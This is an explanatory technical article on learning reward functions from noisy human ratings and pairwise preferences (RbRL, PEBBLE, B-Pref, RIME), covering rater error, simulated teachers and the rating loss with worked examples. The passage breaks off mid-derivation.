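# Learning reward functions from noisy human ratings

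## What it means to learn a reward from ratings

Learning a reward function from human ratings is a way to train a software agent on a task that has no score. A person watches short clips of the agent's behaviour and labels each one, for example as "bad", "ok" or "good". From these labels, a program learns a function that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the total. Researchers have tried the method mostly on simulated robots that learn to walk, run or reach. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method's usual form, abbreviated RbRL.

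### A walker without a reward

Take a simulated two-legged walker that has to learn to walk forward. At every time step the simulator reports the walker's *state*, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The agent replies with an *action*, here a torque for each joint, and the simulator works out the next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing: for every state, it gives a probability to each possible action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the simulator also sends back a *reward* at every step, a number that might be high when the torso is upright and moving forward. The rewards over a stretch of behaviour add up to the *return*, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return,

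$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward-free environment is an ordinary environment with the reward removed. The walker still moves and falls according to the physics, but the agent receives no reward. The notation in papers is MDP\R, which means a Markov decision process (the formal name for the set-up of states, actions and transitions) without its reward R. The term "reward-free exploration" refers to a separate theoretical setting.

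What fills the gap is a set of rated segments. A segment is a short stretch of states and actions; White and colleagues used 50 time steps, and their human raters saw clips of one to two seconds. Each segment gets one of $n$ ordered labels, the rating classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best). The thing to learn is the reward model $\hat r(s,a)$, normally a neural network, and its outputs summed over a segment $\sigma$ give the predicted return

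$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t\in\sigma}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

(Some versions discount the later steps here too.) The person judges 50 steps at once, but the reward model has to assign a number to each step. If the walker strides well for a second and then trips, the label "bad" does not show which steps were bad. The reward model can only learn that the trip was the problem from many clips, some with a trip and some without.

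### The training loop

Training starts with a period of exploration in which the agent seeks varied behaviour. Without it, a walker applying random joint torques would mostly collapse on the spot, and raters would see little difference between its attempts. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) rewarded the agent for varied behaviour over the first 32,000 time steps, then switched to the learned reward.

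Next, a program picks the segments to show. It can pick at random, but in their simulated tests White and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the segment on which the models' predictions differed most, since a rating there should be the most informative. The person rates the chosen segments, and a fitting procedure then adjusts the reward model so that its predicted returns agree with the ratings. RbRL does this with a cross-entropy loss over the rating classes.

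The policy now trains on $\hat r$ exactly as it would on a real reward. Nearly all of this training uses one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO changes the policy in small steps and learns only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced. SAC stores past behaviour, reuses it many times, and adds a bonus for varied actions. Each refit of the reward model makes the stored rewards out of date, so PEBBLE, a well-known system, recomputes the reward of all stored behaviour after every refit (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *B-Pref*).

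The improved walker produces new clips, the person rates those, and the cycle repeats. White and colleagues updated the reward model every 20,000 steps in a 4-million-step run of their simulated walker test. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) call this cycle the online setting in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They also use an offline setting, where people rate a fixed collection of clips once, the reward model learns from those ratings, and the policy then trains with no further ratings. Offline training is simpler to study, but the fixed collection may contain nothing like the behaviour the policy later learns.

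Rating takes a moderate amount of human time. People in White and colleagues' user study gave about 14 ratings a minute. At that pace, one person would need about 70 minutes without a break to give the 1,000 ratings used in the walker test.

### Why rate at all

A designer could instead write the reward by hand. For the walker, it might be forward speed, but an agent trained on that may well learn to dive forward and fall, since a dive is fast. The designer can then add terms for an upright torso and smooth movement and adjust the weights, but each version can open a new loophole. Exploiting such loopholes is usually called reward hacking. A rater can mark the dive "bad" without having to write a formula that rules it out.

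Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from demonstrations instead, but they need somebody who can perform the task. Nobody can demonstrate the right sequence of joint torques for a simulated walker, although almost anyone can see whether it walks. For example, White and colleagues asked six people to teach Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, to do a backflip. The benchmark has no reward for backflips, so the researchers judged the result by watching videos. They reported that the robot learned the flip.

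A person can also compare two clips and pick the better one. RbRL developed from this approach. White and colleagues mainly object that comparisons are relative. If both clips show the walker on the floor, the rater can prefer one but cannot report that both are bad.

People scored agents' behaviour long before RbRL. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal, to test whether people give reward the way reinforcement learning assumes. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) fitted a model to a trainer's scores of individual actions, and its agent took the action with the highest predicted score. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for the model, and two of the four people who wrote it later co-wrote the RbRL paper.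 Separately, *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning* (El Asri, Piot and colleagues) and *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) used scores for whole stretches of behaviour, so the expert could judge behaviour without having to demonstrate it. Unlike TAMER, RbRL uses labels that cover segments, and its policy aims for long-run return rather than the highest predicted score for the next action.

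### How ratings go wrong

The simplest fault is the random slip, as when a rater looks away, or means "good" and clicks "ok". *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) has the best measurement of how often people contradict themselves. Ninety crowdworkers each rated 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were the same as the first hundred, but nobody told the workers. The task was deliberately easy, but the half of the workers who chose between "good" and "bad" repeated their own label only 76.3% of the time. The other half used a scale from 0 to 10 and repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, though 77.7% of their second ratings fell within two points of the first. The difference between 76.3% and 77.7% was not significant, but the two figures have different baselines. A rater who picks at random would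 repeat his own label half the time when there are two labels, and would come within two points of his first rating about 40% of the time on the eleven-point scale.

Some of these flips may not be mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzes 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to an identical text written by a language model. It attributes only four to faults such as careless reading, and 25 to the person having no settled opinion to report. It is probably easier to have an opinion about a clip of a walker than about a text, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that there is always a "true" label that the rater merely misses.

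Confusing adjacent classes is a milder error than confusing distant ones. A clip near the line between "ok" and "good" may get a different label from one day to the next, but people rarely confuse "bad" with "good". Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: about 70% of the mismatches on the 0–10 scale were off by only one or two points. A training method that treats every wrong class as equally wrong ignores this information.

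Raters' standards also drift during a session. The average score of 74 of the 90 workers moved by roughly a tenth or more between the two halves of a session that lasted about half an hour, and 48 of them became more generous. White and colleagues list fatigue and attention span among the open problems of RbRL. Scores also depend on the order of the clips. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people gave the first robot they saw an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35, whichever robot came first, although individual scores varied a lot. One partial remedy is to remind raters of their own standard. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four clips that the person has already scored next to each new one, and lets the person revise the old scores. Drift is a worse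 problem in an online loop because the walker is also improving. If a rater becomes stricter as the walker gets better, a "good" from the first ten minutes and an "ok" from the last ten may describe the same gait.

People also use rating scales differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose how many rating classes to use, their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some people are also more severe than others. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), one reviewer of an AI system scored lower than the other in every batch, by 0.77 standard deviations on average. This offset is easy to correct if both people rate some of the same items. It is harder to correct for people applying different criteria. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 people who scored a robot's attempts at a card game, all with the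 same goal in mind. When the robot failed, nine gave partial credit only for the number of correct cards, seven only for how far the chosen cards obeyed the rules of the game, and twenty for both. People rating the walker might split in the same way, with one marking for speed and another for posture. Both would be reasonable, but their pooled labels would contradict each other.

Systematic bias is the most damaging fault, because it depends on what the clip shows and more labels do not average it away. If raters mistake energetic flailing for progress, they will do so every time, and the reward model will learn that flailing is good. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) distinguish such errors from uniform noise using a function that gives the probability that a rater reverses a correct judgement. The noise is uniform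 when this probability is constant, but when it varies with the content of the clips, such as how similar they look or how large the torques are, the errors have a pattern that a learner can pick up. In tests using comparisons from simulated raters, with five runs per setting, a method built to filter out uniform errors often did worse against patterned ones than methods with no filter.

The usual check, which is to hold back some labels and see whether the reward model predicts them, also fails to catch this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that held-back labels from the same raters contain the same bias. The paper is concerned with raters under sustained strain, and the size of the effect is unknown.

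### What a simulated rater leaves out

Most experiments on rating-based learning use a simulated rater, a short program, instead of people. The program adds up the environment reward over a segment, which is the benchmark's own reward and is never shown to the learner, and assigns the total to one of several bins. Suppose a segment's total can be between 0 and 50 and there are three classes. With evenly spaced bins, the boundaries are at 16.7 and 33.3, so a segment that totals 16 is rated "bad", while segments that total 17 and 33 are both rated "ok".

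This lets the program produce a thousand labels instantly, and lets the researcher score the finished policy with the same hidden reward. But it leaves out all the faults above, because the bins never move, every simulated rater uses the same ones, and a clip worth 16 is "bad" every time. In 2021, Lee and colleagues called perfect simulated judgements unrealistic and built simulated teachers for comparisons that make mistakes 10% of the time, choose partly at random, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Over ten runs per setting, the algorithms they tested often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers. The main simulated experiments of White, Rose, Kharyal and their colleagues still use bins without errors.

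For their offline simulations, Kharyal and colleagues drew an equal number of clips from each rating class, but their human participants used the classes very unevenly, and some used a class for only one clip. The participants also often gave different labels to clips with nearly the same environment return. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the environment reward omits. They may be right, but noise would produce the same pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the environment reward alone.

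The design is also somewhat circular. When the same reward generates the ratings and grades the policy, the experiment measures how well a method recovers a known score from coarse labels. It doesn't measure whether a person would be happy with the resulting walk, and researchers often don't test this. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work on comparisons from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than the authors.

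### Three things called "consistency"

Papers in this area use "consistency" for three different properties. Rose and colleagues use it for *fit to the ratings* when they write that a low training loss means a high degree of consistency between the human ratings and the ratings that the reward model predicts. In the same paper, they use it for *stability* when they credit their tuned version of RbRL with better consistency across numbers of rating classes and across ten runs, meaning that its final performance varies less. White and colleagues use it for *rater consistency*, which is whether a person gives the same label to the same clip or to equally good clips, when they worry that tired users may not rate consistently.

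A learned reward can fit the ratings closely, come from a consistent rater, or give stable results without producing a good gait. A large enough neural network can fit the labels of a rater who clicked at random very well, although those labels contain no information about walking. A perfectly consistent rater who likes flailing will produce a walker that flails. A method can also be stable because all ten runs end in the same bad gait.

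## Learning from pairwise preferences

RbRL takes most of its design from the older method of comparing two clips. White and colleagues kept that method's reward networks and adapted its way of choosing clips. They changed the question the rater answers and therefore the formula that connects the answer to the predicted return. The older formula is simpler, and most experiments on noisy answers have used it.

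### From a choice to a loss

Suppose a person compares two segments of the walker's behaviour, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and the reward model predicts returns $\hat R(\sigma^1)$ and $\hat R(\sigma^2)$ for them. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, gives the probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

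Only the difference between the two returns matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the person's answers:

$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big).$$

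Here $\mu$ records the answer. It is $(1,0)$ if the person picks the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie.

If the predicted returns of two segments are 3 and 2, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is $-\ln 0.73=0.31$ if the person picks the first segment and $-\ln 0.27=1.31$ if they pick the second. In both cases, training raises the predicted return of the chosen segment and lowers that of the other. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to each predicted return equals the probability the model gave to the segment that was not chosen, which is 0.27 if the person picks the first segment and 0.73 if they pick the second.

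This makes the loss sensitive to misclicks. If the predicted returns are 10 and 0, a correct answer produces a gradient of only about 0.00005 in magnitude, because the model already predicts that answer with near certainty, while a misclick produces a gradient of almost 1. One misclick therefore offsets roughly 22,000 correct answers to equally obvious pairs.

### The first large experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) applied this loss to deep reinforcement learning. Earlier work on comparisons had mostly used small problems or rewards built from hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, with one or two sentences of instructions per task.

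To handle misclicks, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when one clip is obviously better, and the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost none in such cases. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\hat P+0.05$, which never falls below 5%. In the example with returns of 10 and 0, this reduces the loss on a misclick from 10 to 3, and the size of the gradient with respect to each return from almost 1 to less than 0.001.

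On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched an agent trained on the environment reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 error-free simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than that agent, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, but they were clearly better on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors had been told to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and this was a useful hint.

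Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents mostly did about as well as those trained on simulated answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The comparisons between human and simulated answers are only suggestive, because each human result comes from a single run, compared with five simulated runs per robot task and three per Atari game, and an author gave the answers for two of the robot tasks. The stronger result is that the method worked on most of the fifteen tasks with at most about five hours of human time each.

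They also found that people have to keep comparing behaviors while the agent learns. When the reward model used only comparisons from the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played very long rallies.

Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed. It added an exploration period before the first comparison, during which it rewarded the agent for reaching states far from those already visited. It also switched to SAC, which was workable because PEBBLE recomputed the stored rewards. For comparison, it chose the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the environment reward on three locomotion tasks, over ten runs. A version of the 2017 method with 2,100 comparisons did not match its baseline, PPO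 trained on the environment reward.

The PEBBLE paper's tests with human feedback were small, and the authors did the rating themselves. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also found that a walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward could get the maximum score by walking on one leg, and they used 200 comparisons to teach it to use both.

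### What each kind of error costs

Most of these simulated tests assumed a teacher who never errs. B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built later in 2021, changes one thing about this perfect teacher at a time:

- **Mistake** flips the correct answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair.
- **Stoc** draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the environment reward. It errs 27% of the time when two returns differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5.
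- **Skip** refuses to answer when both segments have low returns.
- **Equal** declares a tie when the two returns are close. For both Skip and Equal, the threshold is 10% of what the current policy earns in an average segment, so it rises as the agent improves.
- **Myopic** gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step segment, the last seven steps count for more than the other 43 together.

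PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, but fairly well with the perfect, Skip and Equal teachers. B-Pref presents these scores as plots, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, ran PEBBLE against most of the same teachers and reported the numbers. Each cell below gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. Scores are environment returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates in percent for Button Press and Hammer.

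| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 | 100 ± 0 | 37 ± 45 |
| Equal | 931 ± 18 | 743 ± 107 | 100 ± 0 | 53 ± 34 |
| Skip | 904 ± 27 | 776 ± 66 | 100 ± 0 | 55 ± 34 |
| Myopic | 763 ± 166 | 623 ± 200 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 48 ± 40 |
| 10% flipped | 749 ± 123 | 292 ± 166 | 93 ± 11 | 37 ± 41 |
| 20% flipped | 490 ± 252 | 171 ± 26 | 22 ± 15 | 20 ± 18 |
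| 30% flipped | 230 ± 172 | 125 ± 38 | 18 ± 25 | 16 ± 12 |

The rows with flipped answers come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so small differences between them and the rows above mean little. The large differences are hard to attribute to the change of experiment. Flipping one answer in ten more than halves the Quadruped score, and flipping one in five lowers Button Press from near-perfect to 22%. Looking mainly at the end of the clip lowers the walker's score by about 13% and makes its results much less predictable, but does not visibly lower scores on the other tasks. Hammer results vary so much between runs that five runs are too few to draw conclusions about the milder faults.

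Letting the teacher declare ties or skip pairs does not hurt performance and may improve it. Most of the gains are within the spread of results, but B-Pref's own experiments also showed gains on Quadruped. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, and the loss then treats that answer the same as a choice between a walk and a fall.

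### Filtering out wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a simple fix that replaces each answer of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05. It helped only marginally in five runs on the walker. This differs from the correction in the 2017 paper, which they said they were following. Smoothing changes the recorded answer rather than the model's prediction, so a misclick on an obvious pair still gives a push of about 0.95. Their result therefore doesn't show that the 10% assumption fails.

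RIME looks for the wrong answers instead. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model has learned roughly what good walking looks like, a flipped answer should have an unusually high loss. Cheng and colleagues derive how high. Suppose the loss on correct answers never exceeds $\rho$. The model then gives the true choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the loss on a flipped answer is at least

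$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho=0.3$, for example, every flipped answer has a loss of at least 1.35.

In practice, RIME sets $\rho$ to the highest loss among the answers it treated as correct at the last update, and adds a margin that is wide early in training and narrows later. It trains on answers whose loss is below the resulting threshold and ignores most of the others. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gave the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer before training on it.

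An untrained reward model can't identify wrong answers, so using it to filter them risks discarding good ones and reinforcing its own errors. RIME therefore gives the reward model a *warm start* by training it to predict the exploration reward during the exploration phase. This makes the switch to the learned reward less abrupt, so the agent keeps more of what it learned while exploring, though it doesn't teach the reward model anything about walking.

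With 30% of answers flipped and 1,000 comparisons, RIME scored 741 ± 139 on the walker, while PEBBLE scored 431 ± 157. On Button Press, with 20,000 comparisons, RIME succeeded 80 ± 28% of the time and PEBBLE 22 ± 14%. On the walker, both parts of RIME were necessary: the filter without the warm start scored 457, and the warm start without the filter scored 483. On Button Press, the filter accounted for most of the improvement. A cruder filter, which drops up to 30% of the answers with the highest loss, succeeded 74 ± 21% of the time on Button Press and scored 572 ± 247 on the walker, but its cap happened to equal the true error rate, which nobody would know with human raters.

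RIME makes good use of a large set of noisy answers, but it helps much less when answers are both few and very noisy. When Cheng and colleagues halved the budget on the walker to 500 comparisons at the same 30% error rate, RIME's score fell to 493. With the smallest budgets on Quadruped and Hammer, it did no better than PEBBLE, scoring 117 against 125 on Quadruped and 1.8% against 15.7% on Hammer.

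Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics teach Hopper to backflip, with 100 comparisons each. The students saw clips from RIME and PEBBLE shuffled together, so they didn't know which agent they were judging. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. In simulation, the researchers counted RIME as having failed on the running task Cheetah with 40% of answers flipped, even with 10,000 comparisons. Backflips may be an easier task, but it seems more likely that many of the students' "errors" were disagreements about near-ties or about what makes a good backflip. Such disagreements do less damage than randomly flipped answers.

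Later methods rely less on filtering. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, learn a single representation of the segments that people preferred, and reward the agent for behaviour similar to it. This should dilute a wrong answer among many others, whereas a wrong answer can dominate the Bradley-Terry loss. They report competitive and more stable performance on offline benchmarks with varying rates of labelling errors, with statistically significant improvements over the methods they compared against. *TREND* (2025) adds expert demonstrations to cope with answers from a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text), up to 40% of which were wrong. It reports an improvement of more than 40% in the success rate on a drawer-opening task, but it needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, a requirement that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

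There is also more reason now to doubt that wrong answers stand out, because a reward model can learn errors that depend on what the clips show. Those errors then have a low loss and pass the filter. This may be why filtering often backfired in tests by Li and colleagues, who also found that language models acting as raters make errors that similarly depend on the content.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human comparisons in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and found that 60% of the answers in one and 55% in the other contradicted the environment reward. The paper attributes its own method's weak results on those tasks to this noise. When it artificially flipped answers for a four-legged robot, all the preference methods got worse as the flip rate approached 50%, over five runs. But random answers would contradict the reward only about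 half the time, so a rate of 60%, unless it is a fluke of a small sample, means that people were judging by something that runs against the reward. Filtering out noise can't fix that disagreement, and it shouldn't be fixed if the raters' standard is the right one.

### The case for ratings, and the replies

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a rating with five classes can carry up to 2.3 bits. White and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons inefficient. Random errors lower both limits quickly. If errors flip 10% of the answers, a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits, and if they flip 30%, at most 0.12. The advantage of ratings in practice therefore depends on how often people err on each kind of question.

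Preference methods can also choose more informative pairs to compare. An answer provides a full bit of information only if it was unpredictable, so PEBBLE and B-Pref select pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. This beat random selection on Quadruped, even though the Equal teacher declared more ties on the selected pairs. It made no difference for PEBBLE on Walker and Cheetah, and Christiano and colleagues found that it hurt performance on some tasks.

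White and colleagues also object that a comparison doesn't show *how much* better one clip is. A single answer doesn't, but the loss can represent strength of preference, because $\mu$ can take any value between 0 and 1. If "slightly better" counts as $(0.75,0.25)$, the loss is lowest when the predicted returns differ by $\ln 3\approx1.1$. A rater with such a scale could separate a marginal win from an obvious one. But somebody has to decide that "slightly" means 0.75, and people will use the word differently, so the scale brings back one of the main problems of ratings. The experiments of Christiano, Lee, Cheng and their colleagues all used only win, lose and tie.

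The objection that comparisons don't measure absolute quality is the strongest of the four, because it follows from the formula. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the difference in return between two segments of equal length, so every predicted preference stays the same. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the best clip so far is any good, no matter how many are collected. White and colleagues worry that the agent may get stuck in mediocre behaviour without any sign of it. Letting raters answer "can't compare" doesn't help, since Christiano and colleagues discarded those answers and so lost the information that both clips were bad.

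The missing level often doesn't matter for training the policy, because adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if every episode lasts equally long. But the constant matters a lot if the walker's episode ends when it falls. The walker then gains from staying up by any means if the constant is high, and from falling at once if it is low enough. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their tasks, mainly because the agent could learn from them that falling is bad. Comparing each new clip with a fixed clip of barely acceptable walking would recover the level, but this is effectively a two-class rating.

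The remaining complaint about pairwise preferences is that similar clips are hard to compare. People take longer over them and answer less accurately, yet many systems require them to pick a winner. Allowing ties addresses this well, given how little the Equal teacher's ties hurt performance in the table above. White and colleagues answer that a tie still doesn't show whether both clips were good or both bad. But they concede that ties may matter for fine-tuning, since two clips rated "good" can still differ. Ratings also have hard cases, when a clip falls near the boundary between two classes.

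Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested scores without any human inconsistency, by training the reward model to predict each segment's exact environment return with a squared-error loss. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels and five runs, this did much worse than learning from comparisons, although an exact return contains far more information than a choice between two clips. On Atari, neither was consistently better. They attribute the poor robot results to the scale of the returns, which varies greatly on those tasks and makes the returns hard to predict. The result is evidence against fitting raw scores, but much weaker evidence against RbRL, which rescales the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1 and only sorts them into a few classes.

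## The cross-entropy model of ratings

A predicted return has no natural units. An untrained reward model might give a clip of the walker a return of 12 or −3,000, and neither number corresponds to the label "ok". To connect returns to labels, RbRL rescales the returns to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into one interval for each rating class. A formula then converts a clip's position in the range into a probability for each class. The loss is low when the labels the rater chose have high probabilities.

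### From returns to probabilities

Suppose a person has rated six clips and called three of them "bad", two "ok" and one "good". The reward model first adds up its outputs over each clip. White and colleagues discount the later steps in this sum:

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the last step of a 50-step clip counts for 61% as much as the first. If people judge a clip mostly by how it ends, as B-Pref's Myopic teacher does, the weights should increase over the clip instead of decreasing.

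Let the six predicted returns be 10, 14, 18, 20, 26 and 30. Min-max normalization subtracts the lowest return and divides by the range:

$$\tilde R(\sigma)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma'}\hat R(\sigma')}{\max_{\sigma'}\hat R(\sigma')-\min_{\sigma'}\hat R(\sigma')}.$$

The normalized returns are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. White and colleagues take the minimum and maximum over all the rated clips. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes them over each training batch, so the same clip may have a normalized return of 0.3 in one batch and 1 in the next.

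Next come the class boundaries $B_0,\dots,B_n$. The outer two are fixed at $B_0=0$ and $B_n=1$. To place the others, White and colleagues sort the normalized returns from lowest to highest and count off as many clips for each class as the rater put there. If $N_i$ is the number of clips that the rater placed below class $i$, then

$$B_i=\tfrac12\left(\tilde R_{(N_i)}+\tilde R_{(N_i+1)}\right),$$

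where $\tilde R_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest return. The rater called three clips "bad", so $B_1$ lies halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.45. Five clips are below "good", so $B_2$ lies halfway between 0.8 and 1, at 0.9. A class that the rater never used has zero width.

This rule matches only the number of clips in each class, so the reward model's three lowest clips need not be the three that the rater called "bad". White and colleagues chose the rule because people use labels in different proportions. If a severe rater had called five of the six clips "bad" and one "ok", the boundary between those classes would be at 0.9 instead of 0.45. The rule therefore adjusts for how severe one rater is, but a single set of boundaries can't fit several raters of different severity, or one rater whose standard drifts.

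Unlike a simulated rater's fixed bins, these boundaries cut the predicted returns, and they move whenever the reward model changes.

The probability that the rater gives clip $\sigma$ the label $i$ is then

$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{j+1})}},$$

where $k$ is the sharpness parameter. The product in the exponent is negative when the return lies between the two boundaries of a class and positive when it lies outside them. For the clip at 0.8, the products are

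- "bad": $(0.8-0)(0.8-0.45)=0.28$
- "ok": $(0.8-0.45)(0.8-0.9)=-0.035$
- "good": $(0.8-0.9)(0.8-1)=0.02$

With $k=1$, the exponentials are 0.756, 1.036 and 0.980, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.37 and 0.35. With $k=30$, the exponentials are 0.0002, 2.858 and 0.549, which gives probabilities of 0.00, 0.84 and 0.16.

### The loss

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

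$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mu_\sigma(i)\log Q_\sigma(i).$$

Here $\mu_\sigma(i)$ is 1 for the class the rater chose and 0 for the others, so each clip adds the negative logarithm of its label's probability to the loss. An "ok" for the clip at 0.8 adds 0.98 when $k=1$ and 0.18 when $k=30$.

If the rater's labels follow the same order as the predicted returns, the six labels have these probabilities:

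| Normalized return | Label | Probability at k = 1 | Probability at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | bad | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | bad | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | ok | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | ok | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 1 | good | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The average loss per clip is 0.92 at $k=1$ and 0.14 at $k=30$. If the rater had called the clip at 0.8 "good" and the clip at 1 "ok", the class counts and boundaries would stay the same, but the average loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.69 at $k=30$ and only from 0.92 to 0.93 at $k=1$. Guessing from the class frequencies alone would give an average loss of 1.01.

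### What the rescaling removes

White and colleagues' best argument for ratings was that a person can report that every clip is bad, but min-max normalization removes most of that information from the reward. For clips of equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because the normalization subtracts it. The loss for pairwise preferences is also unchanged by such a constant. If the rater calls all six clips "bad", the best of them still has a normalized return of 1.

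The information remains in the boundaries, which in that case all move up to 1, but only the loss uses them. The policy trains on $\hat r$ alone, so it still lacks the absolute level of reward, which matters when a fall ends the episode. One could restore a level by subtracting a constant from $\hat r$, chosen so that a clip on the boundary between "bad" and "ok" has a return of zero. Clips of different lengths also fix the level to some extent, because adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the return of longer clips more. In Kharyal and colleagues' study with people, for example, the Hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps but were shorter if the robot fell.

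Normalization also removes the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward in RbRL leaves every probability unchanged, whereas under the Bradley-Terry formula a reward model's predictions can become more confident if all its rewards get larger. Normalized returns differ by at most 1, so the researcher has to set the confidence by choosing $k$.

Outliers can weaken that setting. If the predicted return of the best clip rises from 30 to 110 and the others stay the same, the other five normalized returns all lie between 0 and 0.16. At $k=30$, the odds of "ok" against "bad" for the fourth clip then drop from 3.9 to 1.2.

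### Linear log-odds

The formula is simpler than it looks. The following is a derivation from it and not a published result, and it holds the boundaries fixed, whereas in training they move with the returns. Writing $\tilde R$ for $\tilde R(\sigma)$ and expanding the product gives

$$(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})=\tilde R^2-(B_i+B_{i+1})\tilde R+B_iB_{i+1}.$$

The term $\tilde R^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For two neighbouring classes, this leaves

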